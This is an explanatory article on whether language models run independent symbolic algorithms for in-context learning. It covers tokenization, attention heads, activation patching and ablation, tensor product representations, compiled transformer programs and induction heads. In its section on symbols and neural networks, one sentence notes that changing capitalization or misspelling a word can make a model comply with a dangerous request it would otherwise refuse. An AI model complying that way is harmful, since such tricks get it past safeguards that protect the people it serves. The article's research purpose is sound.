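# Do Language Models Run an Independent Symbolic Algorithm for In-Context Learning?

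## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer behind it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or patterns in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Take the prompt "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->". A large enough model will typically continue it with "Hund", the German for dog, although the prompt gives only two examples and doesn't mention German or translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contrasts in-context learning with fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights for a task using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Answering a prompt changed none of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. Whatever a model picks up from the examples in a prompt exists only in the temporary values it computes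 while processing that prompt.

The word "Hund" does not occur in the prompt, so the model must have learned it in training. The two examples can supply the task, that is, what to do with "dog". Brown and colleagues stayed neutral, in a footnote, on whether a model really learns a new task at such moments or just recognizes a pattern from training. Much of the later dispute is about this question.

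Part of the dispute, though, comes from people using one name for different things. Most of the literature defines in-context learning as learning a map from inputs to labels out of worked examples, as in the prompt above. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, use a broader definition that includes any prediction for which the model has to recover a distribution over tokens (roughly, which words are likely to come next) from the context and use it. A model that sees a string of random words twice and completes the second copy is then learning in context, though the string has no labels and is hardly a task. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use an even more general measure, which is how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it. They score this as the loss (the penalty for a bad prediction) at the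 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th.

Niu and colleagues trace some of the field's contradictory results to this. One study they discuss, by Golchin and colleagues (2024), used standard language benchmarks, which may have leaked into the training data, and found that performance correlated strongly with memorization wherever examples helped. Olsson and colleagues studied repeated patterns, where remembering the training text helps little, and described a simple algorithm. Both groups could be right about what they measured. Repeating a pattern from the context is plausibly a precondition for learning a labelling task, but several steps separate the two, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

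### Tokens and the token index

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Words are often split in unexpected places. For example, one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside models.

Most current models get their tokens by byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. It starts from single characters, counts neighbouring pairs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first merges join "r" to the end-of-word mark, then "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the marked "r". The word "lower", which was not in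 the dictionary, is then split into two tokens, "low" and "er".

Every merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the entries get consecutive numbers. A token's number is its token index. (Olsson and colleagues use the same phrase for a token's position in the text.) Since common strings merge first, a low index tends to mean a common token. Niu and colleagues therefore use the index as a stand-in for frequency when they study whether models handle rare tokens worse than common ones. Counting the tokens directly would be difficult, because web-scale training data takes enormous computing power to count and many developers have not disclosed their data.

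A token's index can stand in for its frequency in a trend over thousands of tokens, but it is a poor guide to the frequency of any particular token. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) attributes the order of merges mostly to how frequent strings are in the text used to build the tokenizer. But the index records when a merge happened, and *Token-Native Storage* (2026) points out that a common token can have index 40,000 while a rare one has index 400. A case from Sennrich and colleagues suggests one way this can happen. In their data, "safeguar" became a symbol on the way to "safeguard", and the later merge then absorbed every occurrence of it. The fragment keeps the lower index although it never appears on its own.

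### From the prompt to a prediction

The models discussed here are transformers. A transformer begins with an embedding, a table that gives each token in the vocabulary a vector (a long list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position in the prompt. Each layer has an attention part, which can draw on other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. Each part takes the current vector as input and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so what one layer adds stays available to later ones unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector into one score for each token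 in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model has only the current token as input, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given the translation prompt, it would predict whatever most often comes after an arrow, regardless of the earlier words "cat", "owl" and "dog". To use those words, a model has to carry information from earlier positions to the last one, which a transformer does through attention.

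Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones (never later ones). The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, passes it through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Writing x for the residual stream, i for the current position and j for the positions it can draw on, and leaving out a scaling constant:

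- query, key and value: qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ
- attention weights: Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ)
- what the head adds at position i: W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An attention head uses queries and keys to determine where information comes from, and values to determine what gets moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, which is one reason the idea of a symbolic algorithm inside a transformer is not far-fetched. A head could in principle pick out a position by its role in a pattern and fetch whatever token is there, much as a program looks up a variable. The architecture permits such heads but does not guarantee that any trained model has them.

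The model learns its heads during training; no one designs them by hand. It repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the deflationary view that the result is a gigantic table of word-sequence counts, such as how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". They argue that the training objective leaves open how a model meets it, and that the same model can combine such crude statistics with more abstract mechanisms. If they are right, evidence for an abstract mechanism on one task does not rule out crude statistics on the next.

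### Patching and ablation

A head attending to the right place is weak evidence that the answer depends on that head. Researchers therefore intervene on the model and see how the output changes, commonly using two kinds of intervention.

Activation patching replaces an internal value, or activation, with one recorded on another prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, they run a model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and save its internal states. The same model predicts "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the residual stream at one position in layer 20 with the saved state from the word "Tower". The model now predicts "Paris", so the state at that position can by itself change the answer in this context.

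Such a test can detect only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with several others. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language.

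A successful patch also doesn't show that the model needs the part. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. Patching the right information into one of them restores the answer, but breaking one does no harm because the other still works. If the answer requires both heads, breaking either one ruins it, and repairing only one doesn't restore it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) generalize this concern in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The effect that patching measures for a component also includes its interactions with the state of other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, this makes some components look more important than they are and hides others completely.

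Ablation switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value, to see whether the model needs it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) applies ablation to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The models had to predict made-up token sequences from the pattern in the context. With all induction heads set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. When the experimenters instead switched off an equal number of other heads, picked at random, accuracy barely changed. They needed this control because removing that many heads at once might harm performance regardless of which heads were removed.

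It is harder to draw a conclusion from an ablation that has little effect, because some models have backup heads, which contribute little in a normal run but take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was. A claim about a mechanism is therefore better supported when patching and ablation agree on more than one set of prompts.

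### Pythia and Llama 3

Both methods require access to a model's internals, so this research depends on models with public weights. Two families come up most often.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models built specifically for research. Its eight sizes range from 70 million parameters, with 6 layers of 8 heads, to 12 billion, with 36 layers of 40 heads. The developers trained every size on the same public data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an English text collection. They trained a second set of eight models on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. They also saved each model at 154 points during training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousand steps. Researchers can use these checkpoints to see when an ability appears and whether more training removes a weakness. Niu and colleagues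 use the full range of sizes, plus two smaller Pythia models with 14 and 31 million parameters.

Meta's Llama 3 family is larger and more capable. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) describes versions 3 to 3.3, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the experiments on in-context mechanisms use the family's smaller models. Niu and colleagues test four, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Meta has not disclosed the training data, which makes it harder to determine what a Llama model could have memorized.

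The token index is also easier to interpret for Pythia. Its tokenizer comes from the Pile, which the models also trained on, so the merge order and the training frequencies come from the same text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that 100,000 of Llama 3's 128,000 tokens come from an existing OpenAI tokenizer and that Meta added the other 28,000 for languages other than English. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) identifies the first 100,000 merges as those of GPT-3.5. The index of an ordinary English token in Llama 3 thus reflects how common the string was in text that OpenAI chose some time before Meta trained the model. Its frequency in Meta's training data is probably similar, but nobody outside Meta can check.

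The translation prompt cannot show how a model arrives at "Hund", because pairs like "dog" and "Hund" may well appear together in the training data. There are three main explanations. With memorization, the model answers correctly because the same text, or text with similar word-sequence statistics, was in that data. A symbolic algorithm binds items to variables and acts on them by their role, whatever the items are. Statistical generalization, which Niu and colleagues favour, lies between the two. The model can follow a pattern that was not in its training data, but how well it does so still depends on how common the tokens are and how the task is set up.

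## What an independent symbolic algorithm would be, and how to test for one

A symbolic algorithm needs variables, a way to bind a token to a variable, operations that depend only on which variable a token fills, and a way to read the token back at the end. A pattern of three tokens is enough to show all four. Take the prompt "fig moon fig / lamp crow lamp / tin oak". Someone could continue it by hand like this:

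1. Split the prompt into groups at the slashes.
2. Compare the tokens within each complete group. The third is the same as the first, and the second is different. Write A for the first item and B for the second, and both groups have the form ABA.
3. In the unfinished group, bind A to "tin" and B to "oak".
4. The form ABA has an A in third place, so an A comes next.
5. Read back the value of A, which is "tin".

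Step 2 uses the tokens only to check whether they are the same, and step 4 doesn't use them at all. If "the" and "xylem" replace "tin" and "oak", the same steps give "the". If the examples in the original prompt were "fig moon moon / lamp crow crow" instead, the form would be ABB and the answer "oak", although the last group hasn't changed. A procedure that uses only the last two tokens therefore can't get both prompts right.

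*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of 13 properties of symbolic computation. Two of them are binding a role to a value and reading the value back. Others concern phrases, which can move as a whole and contain smaller phrases, including phrases of the same type. ABA requires none of these phrase properties because each variable holds a single token, so a model that handled ABA perfectly would have shown only a small part of what symbolic systems can do.

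Calling the algorithm "independent" adds two requirements. Token invariance means that performance stays the same when any other tokens fill the pattern. Layout invariance means that performance stays the same when gaps, positions or distractors change but the rule does not. Niu and colleagues describe the hypothesis they reject as an algorithm that works "irrespective of the task structure or token statistics". They dispute a claim by Olsson and colleagues that a model that has seen token A followed by token B will predict B when A appears again, whatever A and B are.

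### Three claims of rising strength

When people say that language models run symbolic algorithms, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that a model generalizes beyond stored text. It requires only correct answers on sequences that the training data doesn't contain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which about 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. We can infer little from this about how the model produced them, because a network could form new structures by blending many similar sentences, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a variable.

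A stronger claim is that the model uses some variable-like representations. A component of the residual stream would represent a role such as A, take the same form whichever token fills the role, and affect the answer. This could be true for some tasks and not others, and the component could operate alongside ordinary word statistics.

The strongest claim is that the model runs an independent symbolic algorithm, meaning a rule that token statistics and layout don't affect. This claim includes the other two, but neither of them implies it. For example, a model could have working variables for A and B but lack token invariance, because training seldom adjusted the vectors of rare tokens and left them close together. It would carry out steps 1 to 4 correctly, then sometimes output a neighbour of the right token in step 5.

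Correct answers alone can't establish even the claim about variables. Griffiths and colleagues explain why using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. His computational level describes the problem a system solves, while his algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses. A model that completes ABA correctly in every test fits the rule at the computational level, but its steps might only approximate the rule and might fail on inputs nobody has tried. Griffiths and colleagues are equally cautious about people, whose logical-looking behaviour doesn't prove that they apply rules of inference in their heads.

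### The debate over symbols and neural networks

The question is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system is guaranteed to have this property because it builds both sentences from the same parts and only swaps their roles. The neural networks of the time had no such guarantee, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that those networks were not viable models of the mind.

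Griffiths and colleagues describe two main replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Some critics built specialized networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought possible, and others argued that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Newer architectures trained on perfectly systematic data still often failed to generalize systematically. Large language models do much better, although changing the capitalization or misspelling a word can still make one comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

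The psychologist Gary Marcus put variables at the centre of the dispute. In 1999 he and his colleagues published *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an experiment that used the same ABA and ABB patterns. Infants listened for about two minutes to three-syllable sequences of one form, such as "ga ti ga". They then heard sequences of entirely new syllables, some in the familiar form ("wo fe wo") and some in the other ("wo fe fe"), and listened longer to the unfamiliar form. Learning which syllables tend to follow "ga" or "ti" would not have helped them, because none of those syllables occurred in the test. Marcus took this as evidence that infants represent relations between variables, and in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that the common neural networks of the day lacked the means to do so. The infants clearly generalized beyond what they had heard, but it is harder to tell whether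 they used variables, because listening times show that they noticed a difference but not how. Researchers have since used the same two patterns to look for rule-following attention heads in language models.

By the time of that experiment there was already a mathematical answer to the objection that networks can't bind values to variables. Paul Smolensky worked it out between 1987 and 1990 under the name of tensor product representations. Each role gets a vector and each possible filler gets a vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's, which gives a small matrix. Adding up the matrices for all the roles gives a single matrix that represents the whole structure. For roles A and B with the tokens "tin" and "oak", and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic:

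- roles: A = (0.6, 0.8), B = (0.8, −0.6)
- tokens: tin = (1, 2), oak = (3, 1)
- first row of the matrix: 0.6 × tin + 0.8 × oak = (3, 2)
- second row of the matrix: 0.8 × tin − 0.6 × oak = (−1, 1)

To read back the value of A, we multiply each row by the matching number in A's vector and add the results: 0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (1, 2), which is "tin". Doing the same with B's vector gives (3, 1), which is "oak". This works for any token vectors because it depends only on the role vectors. The dot product of A's vector with itself is 1 and with B's is 0, so everything bound to B cancels out. To change the value of A, we subtract the contribution of "tin" bound to A and add that of the new token, which leaves the value of B unchanged.

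Each of the four numbers in the matrix is a mixture of both bindings, so a researcher who inspected them one at a time would not find any variables. The scheme also shows how a network could have variables and still make errors. Suppose that B's vector were (1, 0), which overlaps with A's. Reading with A's own vector would then give "tin" plus 0.6 times "oak", or (2.8, 2.6), which matches neither token. An exact reading would require a different vector, (0, 1.25), which cancels the overlap. A network that had learned this vector only approximately would usually recover the right token, but might confuse tokens whose vectors are similar.

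### Writing a symbolic program into a transformer

A network that can store bindings in numbers can't necessarily run a rule. Smolensky and colleagues show how a transformer can run one by writing the rule as a program and translating the program into weights. A program in their language, Production System Language (PSL), is a list of productions, each pairing a condition with an action. When the variables at two positions in the prompt satisfy the condition, the action writes new values into the variables at one of those positions. One compiler turns each production into instructions for queries, keys and values, and a second turns those instructions into weight matrices. Each production becomes one layer with one attention head.

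The main example is a task called Swap. The prompt is a worked example, `Q B C V D E A D E V B C`, followed directly by a new question, `Q F G V J K L A`. Q marks the start of a question and A the start of an answer (this A is not the variable in ABA). In the worked example, "B C" and "D E" change places around the V. The network has to do the same with "F G" and "J K L", so the correct continuation is `J K L V F G`. Copying by position would fail because "J K L" is longer than "D E".

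The program first labels every symbol in the prompt. At each position the residual stream holds several variables, each in its own block of numbers. They include the symbol, the region (which question or answer it belongs to), the field (which slot of the template it fills) and whether it comes first in its field. The labelling goes roughly as follows:

1. The markers Q and A divide the prompt into an example question, an example answer, a new question and a new answer, which is still empty apart from its marker.
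2. V occurs in both questions, so it is a fixed separator.
3. "B C" and "D E" occur in both the example question and the example answer, so each fills a slot. The program labels the slots F1 and F2.
4. The two questions have the same order of slots, so in the new question "F G" fills F1 and "J K L" fills F2.

The last eight symbols of the prompt then have these labels:

| Symbol | Q | F | G | V | J | K | L | A |
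|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | new question | new question | new question | new question | new question | new question | new question | new answer |
| Field | FQ | F1 | F1 | FV | F2 | F2 | F2 | FA |
| First in field | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

To produce the answer, the network alternates between an operation that starts a new field (NextField) and one that continues the current field (ContField).

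1. The prompt ends in field FA. In the example answer, F2 comes after FA. NextField therefore outputs the first symbol of F2 in the new question, J.
2. J doesn't complete its field. ContField finds J in the new question and copies the symbol after it, K. It then does the same from K and outputs L.
3. L completes F2. In the example answer FV comes next, so NextField outputs V.
4. F1 comes after FV. NextField outputs F, and ContField adds G.

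ContField does what an induction head does, except that it searches only the new question. NextField is more abstract because it matches slots in the template, regardless of which symbols fill them.

The step from J to K shows how attention can carry out a production. ContField has three requirements for the position to copy from: it must come right after a J, the symbol before it must belong to the new question, and it must not be the first in its field. The query at the current position encodes these requirements, and the key at every other position encodes the corresponding facts about that position. The compiler gives each value of a variable a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying query and key counts the requirements that a position meets. K meets all three, while L meets only two because the symbol before it is K, not J. The network attends only to a position that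 meets all three, so it takes the symbol and field label from K. It adds the new values at double strength to outweigh the old ones, and a clean-up step then resets each variable to a single value.

An ordinary transformer could only approximate this step. With raw scores of 3 and 2, the softmax would give L more than a third as much weight as K. Larger weights in the query and key matrices would widen the gap between the scores and could shrink L's share to almost nothing, but never to exactly zero.

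Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), does something similar for RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. RASP programs operate on whole sequences, while PSL programs read and write variables at individual positions. Smolensky and colleagues walk through a RASP program that reverses the string "abcde". In the first layer, every position attends equally to all five positions and averages a sequence that has a 1 at the start and zeros elsewhere, which gives 0.2. The multilayer perceptron takes the reciprocal to get the string's length, 5, and uses that to compute each position's mirror image (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). In the second layer, every position attends to its mirror image and copies the letter there, which gives "edcba". No step depends on which letters the string contains. Lindner and colleagues proposed using compiled models as test cases for interpretability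 tools, since the correct explanation of such a model is known in advance.

### Why this doesn't settle what trained models do

Smolensky and colleagues say that their work is about what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn. They designed every weight in the Swap network themselves. A language model gets its weights from training to predict text, and the construction doesn't imply that this training would produce the same program, or any symbolic program.

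They also prove that PSL can express every computable function. This makes the framework more powerful but weakens any inference from it to trained models. A type of network that can compute anything computable can also run a lookup table or a crude shortcut, so the proof gives no reason to think a trained model uses one method rather than another.

The compiled network also differs from the models used in most experiments. It has no multilayer perceptrons, and it attends to one exact match or to nothing. One production passes information from a later position to an earlier one, which attention in Pythia and Llama can't do. When the network moves to the next position, it carries over all its variables, whereas an ordinary language model starts the new position from the chosen token and gets everything else through attention. The current program also doesn't allow a symbol to occur twice within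 one question or answer, so it would need changes to handle ABA as a template.

A comparison in the same paper shows how far a trained network can fall short of one compiled to do the same task. Smolensky and colleagues trained several small networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts of the Swap type, with random two-letter strings as symbols. One small GPT-style transformer reached 99.97 per cent accuracy on new prompts with familiar symbols. Its accuracy fell to 0.74 per cent when the slots were filled with capital-letter strings, which had appeared in training only in prompts that required repeating a single symbol. It reached 69 per cent when the slots held seven symbols instead of at most four, and 22 per cent when the template had seven slots instead of at most four. The compiled network got all of the first thousand prompts right in each of these tests.

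The trained transformer would have passed for a symbolic system if it had been tested only on familiar symbols. Its accuracy collapsed on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that it had learned something about particular symbols. Smolensky and colleagues read this the same way. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, which are trained on far more varied text. The group also tested pretrained models in autumn 2024. GPT-4 did best, getting 75 of 100 such prompts right, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 5. So some models could partly do the task without any training on it, but these scores don't show how they did it.

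### Testing a trained model

The simplest test is to replace the tokens. Niu and colleagues fill their patterns with randomly sampled tokens, so that the sequence almost certainly never occurred in the training data. A model that completes it correctly must be generalizing. To test token invariance, they divide the vocabulary into blocks of a thousand consecutive token indices and draw the tokens for each copying prompt from a single block. The pattern and the gap between its two copies are always ten tokens long. If accuracy falls as the indices rise, the model isn't token-invariant. But this test can't distinguish a failure to bind a rare token from a failure to output it after binding it correctly.

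A model can appear to follow a rule when it is relying on the meanings of familiar words. Smolensky and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs "twice x" with "x x" and then asks for "twice a". A model might answer "a a" because it follows the template or because it learned in training what "twice" means. If the prompt pairs "thrice x" with "x x" instead, only a model that follows the template should answer "thrice a" with "a a". Replacing "twice" with a meaningless string such as "GBq3" removes any help from English.

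Passing these tests still doesn't show that a model uses variables, because a shortcut may pass them too. In "fig moon fig / lamp crow lamp / tin oak", copying the token from two places back gives the right answer whatever the tokens are. Prompts with ABB examples would expose a model that always copies from two places back, but not one that uses the examples to pick the distance, two places for ABA and one for ABB. Detecting that shortcut requires changing the layout, for instance to "fig moon = fig / lamp black crow = lamp / tin small round oak =", where no fixed distance works but the rule still gives "tin". A model could also answer correctly by copying the token right after the last slash, but that is more or less what A means in this prompt, so it is doubtful that this should count as a shortcut.

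The general method is to write down the simplest procedures that could produce the right answers, then choose prompts on which their answers differ from the rule's. Griffiths and colleagues call for more diagnostic tasks of this kind. The method can exclude only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

In a layout test, the new layout can make the rule itself harder to identify. Niu and colleagues insert random tokens into a repeated pattern, add distractors, and vary which item of a list the model has to return. A model may do worse on such prompts because it has no layout-invariant rule, or because the examples no longer make clear which rule to follow. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate how examples can fit more than one rule. If two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, one might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because it continues along the number line, and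 the other might guess "3,4 -> 3", because it reuses characters from the example. A layout test is therefore more convincing if a person, or a program that knows only the possible rules, can still work out the answer from the same prompt.

Researchers can test for a variable more directly by patching the model's internal states, using two prompts that differ in both the rule and the tokens. Suppose one prompt has ABA examples and ends in "tin oak", so the answer is "tin". The other has ABB examples and ends in "cup rain", so the answer is "rain". An experimenter copies an internal state from the "cup rain" run into the "tin oak" run. If the state carries the role B, the answer should change to "oak", the value of B in the prompt that receives the patch. If it carries the token, the answer should change to "rain". If nothing changes, that state doesn't determine the answer by itself. The flip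 rate is the share of prompts on which swapping an internal role vector makes the model give the opposite rule's answer, here "oak".

Smolensky and colleagues describe a related experiment by Soulos and colleagues (2020) on a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) that translates commands into sequences of actions. Soulos and colleagues fitted a tensor product representation to the network's hidden vector for "jump twice after run left". They then subtracted the contribution of "twice" in its role and added the contribution of "thrice" in the same role. The network then output the correct actions for "jump thrice after run left". After further swaps, it behaved as if it had been given an entirely different command, such as "walk thrice after look right". This is strong evidence for variable-like representations, because the output changed as expected from the proposed roles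 and fillers. However, the experiment covered only one network and one small artificial language, and swapping common words like "twice" and "thrice" does not test token invariance.

Ablation can then test whether the model needs the parts that the swap identified. The experiment should include a second task that requires copying but no rule, such as repeating a list. If switching off a set of heads ruins ABA but leaves plain copying intact, the heads contribute something specific to the rule. If both tasks fail, the experimenter may only have removed the model's ability to copy tokens. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Griffiths and colleagues note that a well-known circuit in language models, which completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", stops working after small changes in syntax.

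These interventions test independence only if researchers repeat them with rare tokens and in different layouts. Suppose swapping a role vector flipped almost every answer for common words like "tin" and "oak", but only half of the answers for rare word fragments. That result would support the claim that the model uses variables, but count against the claim that its rule is independent of the tokens.

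## Induction heads and the copying of random tokens

Repeating something from earlier in the prompt is the best-understood kind of in-context learning and one of the simplest. Researchers usually write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that when A appears again, the model predicts the token that followed it before. A model that followed this rule exactly for any A and B would be running a small symbolic algorithm.

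### The circuit step by step

A transformer normally needs two attention heads in different layers to carry out the rule. For the prompt "fig moon lamp crow fig", the rule gives "moon".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, and copies the identity of the token there. The residual stream at "moon" now contains information about "fig" as well as "moon".
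2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "fig". Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "moon" encodes that "fig" came before it. Query and key match, and most of the attention goes to "moon".
3. The value at "moon" carries the token itself. The induction head adds it to the residual stream at the final position, which raises the score of "moon" as the next token.

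Step 2 depends on step 1 because a head computes the attention between two positions using only the vectors at those positions. If the vector at "moon" contained no information about "fig", no head could select it as the position to attend to. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

In terms of tensor product representations, "the token before this one" is a role and "fig" is its filler. The head finds "moon" by searching for the position where "fig" fills this role, so the circuit comes close to looking up a variable. But the head searches by comparing vectors. If the model's vector for "fig" were close to its vector for "crow", some of the attention would go to whatever followed "crow". The circuit follows the rule exactly only when the vectors for different tokens are far enough apart.

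Models can also follow the same rule by different steps. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that works with positions. A head in an early layer finds the earlier "fig" and copies its position to the final "fig". The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### Scoring a head

Nobody can yet trace these steps through the weights of a large model, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head must attend to the token that the rule would predict (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give a formula for prefix matching. The prompt is a sequence of s random tokens, followed by the same sequence without its last token. With A[m, n] for the attention weight that position m gives to position n:

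- prefix-matching score = 1/(s − 1) × the sum of A[s + i, i + 1], for i from 1 to s − 1

For "fig moon lamp crow fig moon lamp", s is 4. A good induction head attends from the repeated "fig" at position 5 to "moon" at position 2, from position 6 to position 3, and from position 7 to position 4. If the three attention weights were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head would score 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

A high score doesn't guarantee copying. In their larger models, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the right token but had a negative copying score, which means they didn't promote it.

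A limitation that matters more here is that their test, which used sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times, left out the most and least common tokens. A head could therefore get a near-perfect score and still fail on rare tokens. The score is useful for finding heads that copy, but it doesn't test token invariance.

### What the discoverers of induction heads claimed

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly in all the models with more than one layer, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

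The group compared one model's predictions before and after the change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became better at completing the name "Dursleys", which recurs several times. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". Following the rule would produce both the improvement and the mistake, so the example supports the idea that the model had started to follow it.

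To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the group changed the architecture so that each key could blend information from its own position and the one before, which built step 1 into every layer. One-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Ablation gave stronger evidence. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, as measured by the loss difference.

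The paper's main hypothesis is much broader, that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models too. The group had no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots of each, so the evidence was correlational. Olsson and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that the model learns at this point to combine heads across layers, which would allow many other mechanisms to form at the same time.

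"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" states that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are", and that induction heads don't memorize a fixed table of word-sequence statistics. The main text therefore claims token invariance, but a footnote weakens the claim by adding that the heads "largely decouple" A and B and that some may specialize in certain kinds of tokens.

They call the rule "a simple algorithm", not a symbolic one. Niu and colleagues attribute a symbolic algorithm to them and to Elhage and colleagues, which is understandable given the sentence about A and B. But when Elhage and colleagues introduced induction heads, they compared the heads to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which looks for the most similar earlier case and need not be symbolic.

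Similarity is also central to what Olsson and colleagues call fuzzy matching, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that matched words across English, French and German sentences and also scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

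Niu and colleagues argue that fuzzy matching is compatible with an algorithm, because the head still finds a match and copies what came next. That is fair for the copying, but the matching is harder to classify. If "June" matches "March", attention weights can't show whether this is because the model represents both as months, which would be close to a variable, or because their vectors happen to be similar.

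Alongside their paper, Olsson and colleagues published a replication that measured how closely trained heads follow the exact rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his group had trained two-layer models, replaced a head's attention weights with idealized ones, and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token of the text recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens in a row, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10 per cent. So even in a tiny model, exact matching explained roughly three quarters of what the induction head's attention contributed.

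### The case against pure memorization

The rival view is that models only recall their training data. The worry is reasonable, since Niu and colleagues cite a survey that found contamination levels between 1 and 45 per cent in widely used benchmarks. Golchin and colleagues report in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) that memorization correlates with the gains from examples, and that adding examples to a prompt brings out more memorized material in most cases. The examples contributed most to this effect, even without their labels.

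This is good evidence that memorization contributes to benchmark results, but it doesn't show that memorization explains them fully, because items from a familiar benchmark could both trigger stored text and make the task clearer. Separating these two effects requires a task that no stored text can help with.

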